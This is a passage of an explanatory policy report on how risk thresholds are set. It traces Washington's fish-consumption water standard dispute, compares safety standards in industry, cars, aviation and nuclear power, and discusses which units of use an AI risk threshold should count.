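| Little build-up, eats 175 g a day | 1 in 935,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |

The defence is correct for chemicals that build up strongly. Someone who eats 6.5 grams of fish a day would face a risk well under 1 in a million, even though the state had announced a tolerated risk of 1 in 100,000, because that figure now applied to someone who eats 27 times as much. The heavier fish eater's risk would also fall, from 1 in 37,000 to 1 in 100,000. For chemicals that hardly build up, eating little fish gives no protection, and only the cap would have kept the risk at its previous level.

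Inslee compared the proposal with the old rule, while his critics compared it with the old rule after correcting its fish consumption figure. Both calculations are right, but the old rule is a poor baseline for a claim about tolerated risk. The state had never met its target of 1 in a million for people who eat 175 grams of fish a day, and correcting the figure would have met it for the first time.

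InvestigateWest estimated the difference at roughly 62 extra cancers over 70 years in a population of 6.9 million. This estimate also uses the corrected rule as its baseline. It covers a single pollutant and assumes everyone in the state faces the full permitted risk, so it is more useful as an upper bound than as a forecast. Susewind called a risk of 1 in 100,000 "very, very close to zero".

EPA's guidance also allowed it, because states may tolerate a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 for the general population as long as groups that eat much more fish face no more than 1 in 10,000. Under Inslee's proposal, a person would have had to eat 1.75 kilograms of fish a day to reach the 1 in 10,000 limit for a chemical that builds up strongly in fish. The tribes' objection was therefore more about whether people with treaty rights to fish should count as an exceptional group than about whether the proposal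 was legal.

### Whether anyone could meet the limits

Companies, local governments and a labour organisation had asked for the higher tolerated risk. In a letter to Inslee, they argued that combining a risk of 1 in a million with a high fish consumption figure would produce "largely unattainable ultra-low numeric criteria" and health benefits too small to measure. InvestigateWest agreed that existing wastewater technology could not meet limits as strict as Oregon's fish consumption figure would require. Businesses also pointed out that much of the remaining pollution washed off streets and car parks, and that their treatment plants could not remove it.

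They also wanted predictability. A company planning a treatment plant to last 20 or 30 years needs to know that it won't face a limit it can't meet after 10. The offset did not satisfy Boeing, which warned in The Daily Herald's *New proposal on fish consumption, water rules* that the proposal might do little for water quality and still lead to job losses. Maud Daudon of the Seattle Metropolitan Chamber of Commerce accepted that even a cancer risk level of 1 in 100,000 would tighten the limits significantly, and thought industry would invest to meet them.

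Inslee coupled the proposal with a bill to reduce toxic chemicals at their source, including pollution that the Clean Water Act doesn't cover. The bill, if it had worked, might have protected people more than a stricter limit on factories. But its benefits were uncertain, and the standard itself would have allowed the higher risk.

Environmental groups answered that the Clean Water Act had often set limits first and relied on them to drive new technology. If nobody can meet a limit yet, as businesses argued, that is a good reason to give polluters time, but it doesn't make a higher cancer risk acceptable.

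Oregon had set its fish consumption rate and its tolerated risk separately. In 2011 it adopted a rate of 175 grams a day and kept the risk at 1 in a million, aiming to give 90% of the people who eat fish there that level of protection. Instead of relaxing the risk, it offered relief through variances, which temporarily exempt a polluter or a stretch of water from a limit. This resembled the option that Inslee had turned down.

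A variance leaves the original limit in place, so anyone can compare that limit with what a polluter may discharge. Under federal rules, a variance has an end date and needs EPA's approval. It can still weaken protection, and Janette Brimmer, a lawyer at Earthjustice, told The Daily Herald that her clients feared variances would be another way to cancel the higher fish-consumption figure. Oregon's choice made the concession visible, but how much pollution it allowed depended on how many variances the state granted and for how long.

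### The dispute moves to other inputs

The toxics bill passed the state House in 2015, but the Senate did not act on it, and Inslee held back the rule. In September, EPA proposed its own limits for Washington. In October, Inslee announced that the state would keep the fish consumption figure of 175 grams but return to a cancer risk of 1 in a million, which removed the original offset for nearly every chemical.

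Washington adopted 192 limits for 97 pollutants on 1 August 2016. In November, EPA approved 45, rejected 143 and postponed a decision on four. EPA (2016) issued federal limits for the state at the same time. Both governments now assumed the same fish consumption, body weight and drinking water intake and, except for PCBs, the same tolerated cancer risk, but their limits still differed widely. For the pesticide DDT in waters used for fishing and drinking, the state allowed 0.000025 micrograms per litre and EPA 0.0000012, a 21-fold difference and about twice the tenfold change disputed in 2014.

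| Set of limits | Fish eaten per day | Tolerated cancer risk | Build-up in fish | Share of safe dose for fish and water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rule of 1992 | 6.5 g | 1 in a million | From water only | 100% |
| State rule of 2016 | 175 g | 1 in a million; PCBs 23 in a million | From water only | 100% |
| Federal rule of 2016 | 175 g | 1 in a million | From water, food and sediment where data allow | 50–80% |

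The DDT gap comes from the build-up factor. Washington used bioconcentration factors, which include only what a fish absorbs from the water, while EPA used bioaccumulation factors, which also include what it takes in from food and sediment. For long-lasting chemicals that pass up the food chain, bioconcentration factors can leave out much of the contamination.

The state had reasons for its choice. EPA had published national bioaccumulation factors only in June 2015, after the department had spent years on the rule. Some of these factors relied on data that EPA had collected in the Great Lakes, and the department could not reproduce the values. It also argued that factors for predatory fish did not suit a diet high in shellfish. EPA (2022) disputed this because the people in the survey behind the 175 grams had eaten almost exclusively predatory fish such as salmon. The size of the bioaccumulation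 factor for local fish was indeed uncertain, but the state's method partly left that factor out.

#### The share allotted to fish and water

For chemicals that have a safe dose, the formula contains no tolerated cancer risk. Regulators use:

pollutant limit = (safe daily dose × relative source contribution × body weight) ÷ (water drunk + fish eaten × build-up in fish)

The *relative source contribution* is the share of the safe dose that a regulator allots to particular sources, here local fish and water, leaving the rest for others, such as other food and air. A share of 100% allows the whole safe dose to come from fish and water, even if people also take in the chemical elsewhere. EPA recommends a share between 20% and 80%. Washington chose 100% because the Clean Water Act gave it no control over the other sources.

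The department's 175 grams included all salmon, although many salmon gain most of their weight in the open ocean, outside the waters that the state regulates. The department acknowledged that this choice "offsets other inputs to the equation", including the 100% share.

EPA calculated how large an adjustment the salmon could justify. In national data, people who eat a lot of fish eat 53 grams a day of all kinds and 22 grams of inland and coastal fish, a ratio of 2.4. Multiplying a share of 20% by 2.4 gives 48%, which EPA rounded to 50%. The calculation is rough because it assumes that ocean fish are as contaminated as coastal fish and that the national ratio fits Washington. It supports a share of about 50%, well below 100%, for chemicals that would otherwise have had 20%. For antimony, the state's limit was 12 micrograms per litre and EPA's was 6, the twofold difference that shares of 100%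 and 50% would produce.

#### Working backwards from the limit

For PCBs, the department began with a separate tolerated risk of 40 in a million, the level the state's health department used for its advice on eating fish. With the new inputs, this gave a limit of 0.00029 micrograms per litre, looser than the existing 0.00017. The department decided to keep 0.00017, which corresponded to a tolerated risk of 23 in a million.

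Here the old limit determined the tolerated risk. Assumed fish consumption rose 27-fold and tolerated risk rose 23-fold, with changes in other inputs accounting for the difference. With the same inputs and a risk of 1 in a million, the limit would have been about 0.000007. The Center for Progressive Reform, a critic of the rule, quoted Susewind as saying the department expected no immediate or near-term effect on companies and others with discharge permits.

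### How the dispute ended

Industry groups asked EPA to reconsider, and in May 2019 it reversed 141 of its 143 rejections. EPA now argued that no single input determines how protective a limit is, that its national recommendations were not binding, and that Washington had balanced its choices reasonably. In 2016, EPA had approved state limits based on bioconcentration factors when those limits were strict enough.

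Judging the limits as a whole is sensible, but a cautious choice can offset a lenient one only if both are in the same calculation. EPA cited the strict cancer risk of 1 in a million as one reason to accept the 100% relative source contribution. But the tolerated cancer risk appears only in the cancer formula and the relative source contribution only in the other, so being strict about the risk does not make up for the 100% contribution.

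The department preferred to keep the stricter federal limits even after EPA approved the state's own rule, and the state sued in June 2019. EPA's *Withdrawal of Certain Federal Water Quality Criteria Applicable to Washington* (2020) still removed most of the federal limits, and the state's looser limits took effect in June 2020. A tribe, fishing associations and environmental groups filed a second lawsuit.

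After a change of administration, EPA asked the court to pause the cases while it reconsidered. In November 2022 it restored the 141 limits for 72 pollutants that it had issued in 2016. It concluded that the state's build-up factors, 100% share and separate risk level for PCBs lacked a sound scientific rationale. EPA also noted that many of Washington's rivers flow into Oregon's part of the Columbia, where limits for PCBs and other pollutants were already based on eating 175 grams of fish a day and a cancer risk of 1 in a million.

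The state wrote the federal limits into its own law in November 2024, and on 20 December EPA (2024) approved 145 of them, for 75 pollutants. According to the Washington State Department of Ecology's *Chapter 173-201A WAC (Human Health Criteria)* page, this changed none of the limits in force.

However, the businesses' warning had some basis. By 2019 the department had acknowledged that facilities with discharge permits could not meet limits based on the federal figures, including those for PCBs, and it planned to rely on variances. Washington thus moved towards Oregon's approach of setting a strict limit and deciding separately who may exceed it.

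### The signs of an offset

The first sign of an offset is a factual correction that arrives together with a new judgement about acceptable risk. Better evidence about how much fish people eat is no reason to change the cancer risk they should bear. Applying the correction alone and comparing the result with the proposal reveals the offset. In Washington, the correction alone gave a 27-fold change, compared with 2.7-fold under the proposal.

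A single ratio can reveal an offset in a per-use threshold, but it is not enough when people are exposed to a harm by several routes. The reader then has to recalculate for cases at both extremes, as with the two chemicals, and find the point at which the changes cancel.

A promise that nothing will get worse is another sign of an offset. Inslee needed the cap only because the formula alone would have loosened some limits. Exceptions to the promise are worth calculating separately, and so is any unusually specific input, such as a tolerated risk of 23 in a million, which few people would choose for its own sake. Putting the old limit into the new formula and solving for that input shows whether someone chose it to reproduce the old limit.

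It also helps to ask the people who must comply what they will do differently. If they expect to change nothing after a supposedly large correction, something has probably offset it, although they may already meet the stricter limit.

When a drafter defends a lenient input by pointing to a cautious one, readers should check that both are used in the same calculation and that the cautious input is cautious enough to offset the lenient one. A 100% share for one source needs the same scrutiny, whether the sources are fish and air or several AI providers under a common limit. If two parties agree on the inputs they argued about but still reach different limits, the difference must come from the other inputs, which readers can identify only if the drafter has disclosed them all.

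None of these signs proves that anyone meant to hide anything. Washington's department explained its PCB calculation and its treatment of salmon in public documents, which let others check them.

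## Tie the failure rate to the rate of use, as engineering standards do

Washington's formula had no way to keep its figure for fish consumption up to date. Engineers have the same difficulty when they decide how reliable a shut-off valve, a car's steering or a flight control must be, because that depends on how often people rely on the part, which can change after the standard is published. Standards for industrial plants, cars, aircraft and nuclear reactors connect failure to use in different ways, and they differ most in what happens when the estimate of use is wrong.

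### IEC 61508: failures per demand or per hour

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a chemical tank gets too high. Intertek (2026), a testing company, points out that such a safety function may sit idle for years. For functions that are rarely used, the standard therefore limits the average probability of failure when the function is needed, which is called a demand. For functions in frequent or constant use, it limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. The boundary between rare and frequent use is one demand a year, according to the industrial equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs.

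The standard has four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest:

| Level | Rare use: probability of failure per demand | Frequent or constant use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
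| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

To find the level for a rarely used function, engineers use a formula that Omron (2025), in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, reproduces from the standard's publisher:

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

The hazard rate is how often the dangerous event happens despite the safety function. Suppose a plant's owner tolerates one burst tank in 2,000 years, a hazard rate of 0.0005 a year. If the pressure gets too high once a decade, the demand rate is 0.1 a year, and the shut-off can fail in at most 1 of 200 cases (0.0005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.005), which is level 2. If the pressure gets too high once a year, ten times as often, the allowed failure probability is ten times lower, 1 in 2,000, which is level 3.

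This is the same division that produces a per-use threshold, but it counts only the occasions when the safeguard has to work. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations with the invented health service describes an emergency, and that all its serious harms come from emergencies it fails to recognise. At 500 million conversations a year, the service handles 500,000 emergencies, so a limit of 50 harms a year allows it to miss 1 in 10,000. If more seriously ill people start to rely on the service and the share of emergencies doubles, it can miss only 1 in 20,000 to stay within the limit. A regulator who counted only conversations would not notice the increase in emergencies.

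Omron explains that the formula holds only if the safety system is sufficiently independent of the equipment it protects, since a fault that disables both leads to more accidents than the formula predicts. AI developers may find this condition hard to meet. Suppose that a chatbot writes 10,000 dangerous answers a year and a filter misses 1 in 1,000 of them, so ten get through. But if the filter runs on the same model as the chatbot, some requests may cause both to fail. If those requests produce 2% of the dangerous answers, another 200 get through.

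Each level also covers a wide range of failure rates, so someone who reads only the label can miss a large change in use. If the pressure in the tank gets too high four times a decade instead of once, the shut-off is allowed to fail in only 1 case in 800 rather than 1 in 200, but both limits fall within level 2.

For frequent or constant use, the hazard rate is the number of dangerous failures per hour and doesn't depend on the demand rate. That makes sense for a part that breaks and stays broken, because it will still be broken at the next demand, whether that comes in a minute or an hour. The two halves of the table give nearly the same limit at about one demand a year. Level 3 then allows up to 0.001 dangerous events a year under the first half and, over the 8,760 hours in a year, about 0.0009 under the second.

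A chatbot, by contrast, can give a wrong answer without anything having broken. If each answer is equally likely to be wrong, a service that answers 1,000 requests an hour will make ten times as many mistakes as one that answers 100. An AI standard that copied the hourly column would leave out the rate of use for the busiest services.

### ISO 26262 and ISO 21448: how often drivers meet the situation

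ISO 26262 deals with faults in the electrical and electronic systems of cars. Assessors rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S1, for light injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive. Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and describes how much of their driving people spend in the situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C1 to C3, where C3 means that drivers and others could hardly prevent the harm. Together the ratings give a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. For events that are hard to control, most of the scheme fits in a small table:

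| | E2: under 1% of driving time | E3: 1% to 10% | E4: over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: light or moderate injuries | No special level | A | B |
| S2: severe injuries, survival probable | A | B | C |
| S3: survival uncertain, or death | B | C | D |

One step down in exposure cancels one step up in severity. In an invented case, a steering assistant can pull a car towards oncoming traffic. Assessors first choose S2 and E4, which gives level C. After seeing new crash data, they conclude that people would probably die and raise the severity to S3, which would make the level D. But in the same revision they decide that drivers spend a little less than 10% of their time on roads with oncoming traffic, so they lower the exposure to E3. The level is C again, and it doesn't show that both ratings changed.

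*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) lists the standard's targets for random hardware failures as 1 in 100 million per hour for level D and 1 in 10 million for both B and C. Choosing E3 over E4 therefore allows ten times as many hardware failures if the hazard drops from D to C. If it drops from C to B, the hourly target stays the same and only other requirements become easier.

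An assessor can lower the exposure rating just by dividing a situation into smaller ones. If people spend 12% of their driving time on wet roads, the rating is E4. If the assessor lists wet motorways, wet country roads and wet streets separately, at 4% each, all three get E3. ISO 26262 warns that too detailed a list of situations can lower the level inappropriately. A developer of the health service could do the same by rating advice on chest pain, headaches and fevers as three rare topics.

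The exposure rating also describes a single car. Under ISO 26262, assessors ignore how many cars contain the system, so a manufacturer can't argue that a dangerous fault matters less in a model that sells badly. But the level also stays the same when the model sells well, so usage drift can raise the number of failures without changing the level. If each car drives 400 hours a year and its hardware just meets the target for level D, 10,000 cars will have 0.04 dangerous failures a year, and 10 million cars will have 40.

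ISO 21448, a companion standard, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, such as when a camera mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and the car brakes. AI errors are more like this than like a failed part. The standard offers a calculation that uses probabilities instead of classes. Developers divide an accepted rate of harm by the probability of a situation in which the behaviour is dangerous, and by the probability that harm then follows.

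Suppose that a manufacturer accepts one injury from needless braking in 100 million hours. Drivers have another car close behind them 5% of the time, and needless braking then injures someone in one case in ten. The car may brake needlessly at most once in every 500,000 hours, because 1/100,000,000 ÷ (0.05 × 0.1) = 1/500,000. If drivers really have a car close behind them 9% of the time, the limit becomes once in every 900,000 hours. ISO 26262 puts both 5% and 9% in exposure class E3, so correcting the estimate would not change the class.

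The limit is more precise, but any error in the estimate makes it wrong by the same factor. A manufacturer that estimates the share at 0.5% when it is really 5% gets a limit ten times too loose. The dangerous situations may also be the rare ones for which the manufacturer has the least data.

### Aviation: one in a billion per flight-hour

The figure that opened this discussion, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, goes back to Concorde. In an appendix, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) recounts how British regulators arrived at it:

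| Step | Assumption | Result per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| All severe accidents | The rate at the time | 1 in 1 million |
| Accidents that the aircraft's own systems cause | 10% of the total | 1 in 10 million |
| Each catastrophic failure condition | No more than 100 of them in an aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

A failure condition is a state of the aircraft that one or more faults produce, such as the loss of all flight controls. The regulators assumed an aircraft has 100 of them because adding up the probabilities of every hazard proved impractical. If an aircraft had 300 and each just met the limit, it would pass every test, but its systems would cause three times as many accidents as intended. The assumed count can therefore go out of date, just as an exposure assumption can. A drafter who divides an AI service's limit among ten types of harm faces the same problem if the developer later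 adds features that can cause twenty more types.

In the International Federation of Airworthiness's account, by contrast, aircraft systems were causing four accidents in 10 million hours, and the target of one was meant as an improvement. The limit per failure condition is one in a billion in both accounts, so one cannot tell from the limit alone whether it preserved the existing level of safety, as in the first account, or demanded a fourfold improvement, as in the second.

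Neither version includes the amount of flying. The FAA has left the values unchanged since Concorde because safety in service has remained acceptable, and it says the values are not goals for the accident rate. It may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit because such calculations are uncertain.

The written definition that accompanies the numerical limit does depend on use. The FAA calls a failure condition "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to happen in the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. If a type flies 50 million hours in total, a condition with a rate of exactly one in a billion per flight hour is expected to occur 0.05 times. If a more popular type flies 2 billion hours, the same condition is expected to occur twice, so it meets the numerical limit but not the written definition. The FAA says meeting the limit is not enough if experience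 indicates the failure can occur.

#### How the FAA handles flight length and hidden faults

Manufacturers calculate the probability of failure per flight and then divide it by the length of an average flight, which they have to estimate. Assuming longer flights could therefore make a fault that matters only during landing look safer. If the fault caused a crash in 3 of every billion landings and the average flight lasted three hours, the result would be 1 in a billion per hour, which is just acceptable. The FAA prevents this by having manufacturers divide by one hour when a fault matters only in a particular phase of flight, so the result stays at 3 in a billion however long the flights are.

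For a hidden fault, exposure is the time until someone checks for it. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a hidden fault develops at a rate of 4 per million hours, and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours. The probability that the fault is present reaches 0.4% by the time of the check. The FAA's limit is 0.1% where one further failure would be catastrophic, which checking every 250 hours would meet. Such intervals can become part of the aircraft's required maintenance, so that airlines have to check as often as the calculation assumed.

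The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A low forecast of flying hours cannot weaken that rule. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that all five industries it compares combine firm guarantees with probabilities in this way. It recommends the same approach for AI, but concedes that developers cannot yet give firm guarantees for models whose inner workings they do not understand.

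#### The 1997 commission and the growth of traffic

After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, President Clinton set up the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security under Vice President Al Gore. Its *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) called for the rate of fatal accidents to be cut by a factor of five within ten years. US commercial aviation was already very safe, with 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures, but the rate had hardly changed in two decades. Meanwhile, the number of passengers had passed half a billion a year, and the FAA expected more than 800 million by 2007. If the rate stayed the same, more flights would mean more accidents. Boeing projected that by 2015 an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week.

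*Aviation Safety* (2000), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, quantified this for the United States. Commercial aviation had averaged 6 fatal accidents a year in 1994–96, and the expected growth in flight hours would raise that to 9 by 2007 if the accident rate stayed the same. Cutting the rate by a third would have kept the number at 6. The commission's goal of a fivefold cut would have reduced it to 1.8, so most of the cut was a real improvement and the rest offset the growth in traffic.

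The commission did this without changing the limit of one in a billion. Stricter limits on equipment would probably not have been enough. GAO attributed 58 of the 85 fatal commercial accidents in 1988–97 to pilots losing control, pilots flying controllable aircraft into the ground or water, and problems during approach and landing.

The industry's measured improvement depends on the baseline. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported that the rate had dropped by about 65%, from one fatal accident in nearly 2 million departures to one in about 4.5 million, but those two rates imply a drop of somewhat under 60%. Measured from the commission's figure of 0.3 per million, the drop would be about 26%. The sources may have averaged over different years or counted different flights. GAO had warned in 2000 that the responsible agencies had not agreed on how to measure progress.

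For private and other non-airline flying, officials instead set a limit on the number of fatal accidents, at 350 in 2007. To stay within such a limit, the accident rate must fall as people fly more. Fatal accidents numbered 354 in 1999, and the FAA expected flight hours to grow by nearly 19%, so the rate would have had to fall by about 17%. But a limit on the total can still be lenient. The interim goal of 379 a year was 7% above the 1999 number, and GAO criticised it for failing to encourage further improvement.

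### Nuclear power: a limit for each reactor

According to Behrens and Özcan in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, operators in the United States must show that the probability of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. In France the limit is 1 in 100,000. The limit for each reactor stays the same however much electricity it produces, but the total risk permitted in a country rises with the number of reactors. If 50 reactors each just met the American limit, the country could expect one damaged core in 200 years. With 200 such reactors it could expect one in 50 years, even though every operator complied.

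Britain also has numerical limits for individual plants. For people living outside the site, Zamalloa-Chion gives a maximum radiation dose of 1 millisievert from faults that occur more than once in 1,000 years, 10 millisieverts from those that occur between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, and 100 millisieverts from rarer ones. When EDF Energy assessed its design for a British reactor, it added up the risks from several kinds of radioactive release and compared the total with the regulator's targets, whereas the Concorde regulators had to assume a number of failure conditions. Drafters who borrow British figures should note the edition, because *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) is a new version that the Office for Nuclear Regulation has issued for consultation.

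British officials considered the size of the reactor fleet when they judged what risk was tolerable. In 1988, a minister told Parliament that safety officials found the proposed risk levels tolerable for "the present and proposed PWR programme", meaning the pressurised water reactors that Britain was then building or planning, provided that strict regulation continued (Hansard, 1988). The Health and Safety Executive later calculated that a programme of 20 to 50 modern reactors would be about as likely to kill some hundreds of people as the chemical plants on Canvey Island in Essex (Connor, *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'*).

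A judgement that the risk from 20 reactors is acceptable may not hold for 100, and a limit per reactor does not require anyone to reassess it. But the regulator knows how many reactors there are, because nobody may build or run one without a licence. A regulator that limited each AI health service to 50 serious harms a year would also need to know how many services there are. Each company would have to make its service safer as use grew, but ten companies could together cause 500 harms a year. A company could also split its service into ten products and claim a separate allowance for each.

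In Britain the limits matter less than the duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. Behrens and Özcan explain that operators must show that any further reduction would cost far too much for what it achieved. This duty can become stricter as use grows. Suppose that a better emergency check would cost the health service £1 million a year and prevent one serious harm in every 100 million conversations. At 500 million conversations a year it prevents 5 harms, at £200,000 each. At 5 billion it prevents 50, at £20,000 each, and the company would find it much harder to call the cost excessive. The effect disappears if the cost grows with use, as it would if doctors had to read every conversation. The duty also depends on a regulator judging each case individually, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare decisions.

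### Which designs reveal a change in use

The designs respond very differently if use turns out to be ten times the estimate:

| Design | Where use enters the calculation | Effect of a tenfold correction |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, rare use | Demands per year | Permitted failure probability falls tenfold |
| IEC 61508, constant use | It does not | None |
| ISO 26262 | Share of one car's driving time, in classes | Usually one level stricter for time in the situation, none for more cars |
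| ISO 21448 | Probability of being in the dangerous situation | Permitted rate falls tenfold |
| Aviation's numerical limit | Flight-hours, as the unit | None, and expected accidents rise tenfold |
| Nuclear limit | Reactors, as the unit | None, and expected accidents rise tenfold |

A changed assumption about use is easiest to see in IEC 61508's method for rare use and in ISO 21448. Both keep use as a separate number alongside the tolerated harm and the permitted failure rate, so anyone who has two of the three can calculate the other. ISO 26262 also requires assessors to record exposure, but a supplier who receives only the letter C can't tell whether it means a severe hazard that drivers seldom meet or a milder one that they meet every day. A supplier has the same problem under IEC 61508 if the plant's owner passes on the level without the demand rate.

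Even when the assumed rate of use is stated, someone has to check it against actual use. If the pressure in the chemical tank starts to rise every month, the calculation will still use one demand a year until somebody counts the alarms. The 1997 commission could see the trend in aviation because others were already counting flights and accidents. For the health service, the regulator would need a regular count of emergencies to compare with the 500,000 in the calculation.

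## Choose the unit of use

Aviation regulators count flight-hours, nuclear regulators count reactor-years, and chemical plant engineers count how often a valve has to close. An AI standard could use at least seven units: the token (the word fragment a language model processes), the query, the conversation, the completed task, the agent-hour, the user-year and the model-year. The same system can become safer when measured by one unit and more dangerous when measured by another, as people who measured older risks found.

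### Deaths per hour, per ton and per worker

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate how much risk society accepts in return for a technology's benefits. He assumed that society had found acceptable balances by trial and error, so accident statistics would reveal them. He measured risk as expected deaths per hour of exposure, which let him compare things as different as air travel and a war.

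Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argues that behaviour reveals little about people's values unless one knows what they believed about the risk and what alternatives they had. He also rejects the search for a single acceptable level of risk, because people accept a risk as part of a choice that also has benefits. On the unit of use, Regulation's *A Review of the Record* (1986) notes that people often become more skilled at an activity with practice, so a hang-glider pilot who flies ten hours a year doesn't run ten times the risk of one who flies one hour.

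The Cato Institute, a US think tank, distinguishes the risk of an activity, which can be stated per hour, from the risk an individual accumulates over a month or a year. The EPA's one-in-a-million figure refers to a lifetime of exposure, while Econlib, an economics website, notes that each of us has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying in any given hour. Seventy years contain about 613,000 hours, so a limit of one in a million per hour is some 600,000 times looser than one in a million per lifetime.

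Coal mining shows two reasonable units pointing in opposite directions. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, recount that between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per ton of coal fell sharply while deaths per mine employee rose slightly. Both can happen at once because:

deaths per ton = deaths per worker ÷ tons per worker

Suppose that 100,000 miners dig 500 tons each and 150 of them die, which is 3 deaths per million tons. Better machines then let each miner dig 1,000 tons, and 160 die. Deaths per million tons have fallen to 1.6, but a miner is more likely to die than before.

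Official figures suggest the real increase may have been more than slight. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, the death rate in coal mining had fallen to 150 per 100,000 workers by the early 1950s, then rose before Congress passed a new safety law in 1969. MSHA, the mine-safety regulator, uses another unit and gives a rate of 0.2 deaths per 200,000 hours worked in 1970. If a miner works 2,000 hours a year, that is 200 deaths per 100,000 workers. The comparison is rough because the two agencies may not have counted the same people.

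Kunreuther and Slovic think the right measure depends on one's point of view. A government that needs a certain amount of coal will look at deaths per ton, and a union leader at deaths per worker. The first measure relates deaths to what society gets out of mining, and the second relates them to the number of people who bear the risk. For AI, risk per completed task is like deaths per ton, and risk per user-year is like deaths per worker.

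They add that there is often no right or wrong way to present a risk. A standard needs a firmer basis for choosing the unit, because the company that has to meet the standard can influence how many units it counts. If the unit is based on the length of answers, an AI company can quickly raise its count by making its model write longer ones, while a mining company can't easily report more coal than it dug.

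### Seven units for AI

A drafter can check whether a unit suits a harm by imagining that the number of units doubles and nothing else changes. If the expected harm would roughly double too, the unit fits. If it would stay the same, a company can lower its failure rate by producing more units, without reducing harm.

| Unit | Harms it tracks | Who can count it | How a company can inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
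| Token | Very few; perhaps copying of protected text | The company running the model, exactly | Longer answers, more hidden reasoning |
| Query | A single wrong or dangerous answer | The company running the service | Follow-up questions, automatic retries |
| Conversation | Bad advice that takes several messages to develop | The same company, given a rule for when a conversation ends | Starting a new conversation after every pause |
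| Completed task | Errors in work that somebody relies on | The customer, who knows whether the work was usable | Splitting one job into many, counting bad work as complete |
| Agent-hour | Unauthorised actions during long autonomous work | Whoever keeps the agent's logs | Idle time, slower agents, parallel copies |
| User-year | Harm to one person over time, such as dependence | A company with user accounts, or a survey | Dormant and duplicate accounts |
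| Model-year | Rare catastrophes, such as an attack that a model makes possible | Regulators and the public, from release dates | Releasing many versions with a separate allowance for each |

Tokens are the easiest unit to count, because companies already bill by them, and the easiest to inflate. Take the invented health service again, with its 500 million conversations a year and one serious harm in every 10 million. An update makes its answers four times as long without making the advice better or worse:

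| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per conversation | 500 | 2,000 |
| Serious harms per conversation | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Serious harms per token | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 20 billion |
| Serious harms a year | 50 | 50 |

Harm per token has fallen by 75%, but users are no safer. If the regulator had set the threshold at 1 in 5 billion tokens, the company could now let its advice become four times as dangerous, harm 200 people a year and still comply. Length may affect safety, since a long answer can include a useful warning or bury it, but counting harm per conversation would capture that effect.

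Agent-hours have a similar weakness, because they make faster agents look riskier. Suppose an agent takes an hour to update a company's database and deletes something important in 1 of 10,000 such jobs. If a faster model has the same chance of a mistake per job but finishes in six minutes, its failure rate per hour is ten times higher. A developer held to an hourly threshold would have a reason to slow the agent down or let it idle. The drafter also has to say whether 20 copies working in parallel for an hour count as one agent-hour or 20.

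Hours are still a useful unit for jobs with no clear end, such as monitoring a network all year. For work that does end, completed tasks are harder to manipulate than hours, as long as the customer rather than the developer decides what counts as complete.

A mile is a more reliable unit than any of these because an odometer counts it and others can check the count. Companies that operate driverless cars commonly report crashes per mile, but the risk of a mile depends on the type of road. A fleet might have 2 crashes per million miles in cities and 0.5 on motorways. After 10 million city miles it has had 20 crashes, or 2 per million. It then adds 10 million motorway miles and 5 crashes, and the combined rate drops to 1.25 per million, although the cars drive no better on either type of road.

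An AI company could do the same by adding millions of recipe questions to a service that also gives medical advice. Separate thresholds for different kinds of use would prevent this. Counting only the dangerous occasions, as IEC 61508 does with its demands, would also prevent it if the company and the regulator can agree on how to recognise those occasions.

### What published AI figures count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of distress, in two units at once:

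| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thinking | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures measure how common a need is. They don't show how often the model responded badly. The share of users is larger in every row because people in distress also write about other things, and the two columns are related as follows:

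share of messages = share of users × (flagged messages per affected user ÷ messages per average user)

For psychosis and mania, the term in brackets is about one seventh. If the average user sent 35 messages a week, an affected user would send about 5 that show signs of these conditions. The same calculation doesn't work for suicidal thinking, because OpenAI defined the user and message figures differently. The user figure covers explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

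The share of messages is useful for estimating how much sensitive traffic the model must handle, and the share of users for estimating how many people may need help. Only the share of users is unaffected when people send more messages about other things. If everyone sent twice as many messages about homework, the share of messages showing distress would fall by nearly half, even though just as many people were in distress.

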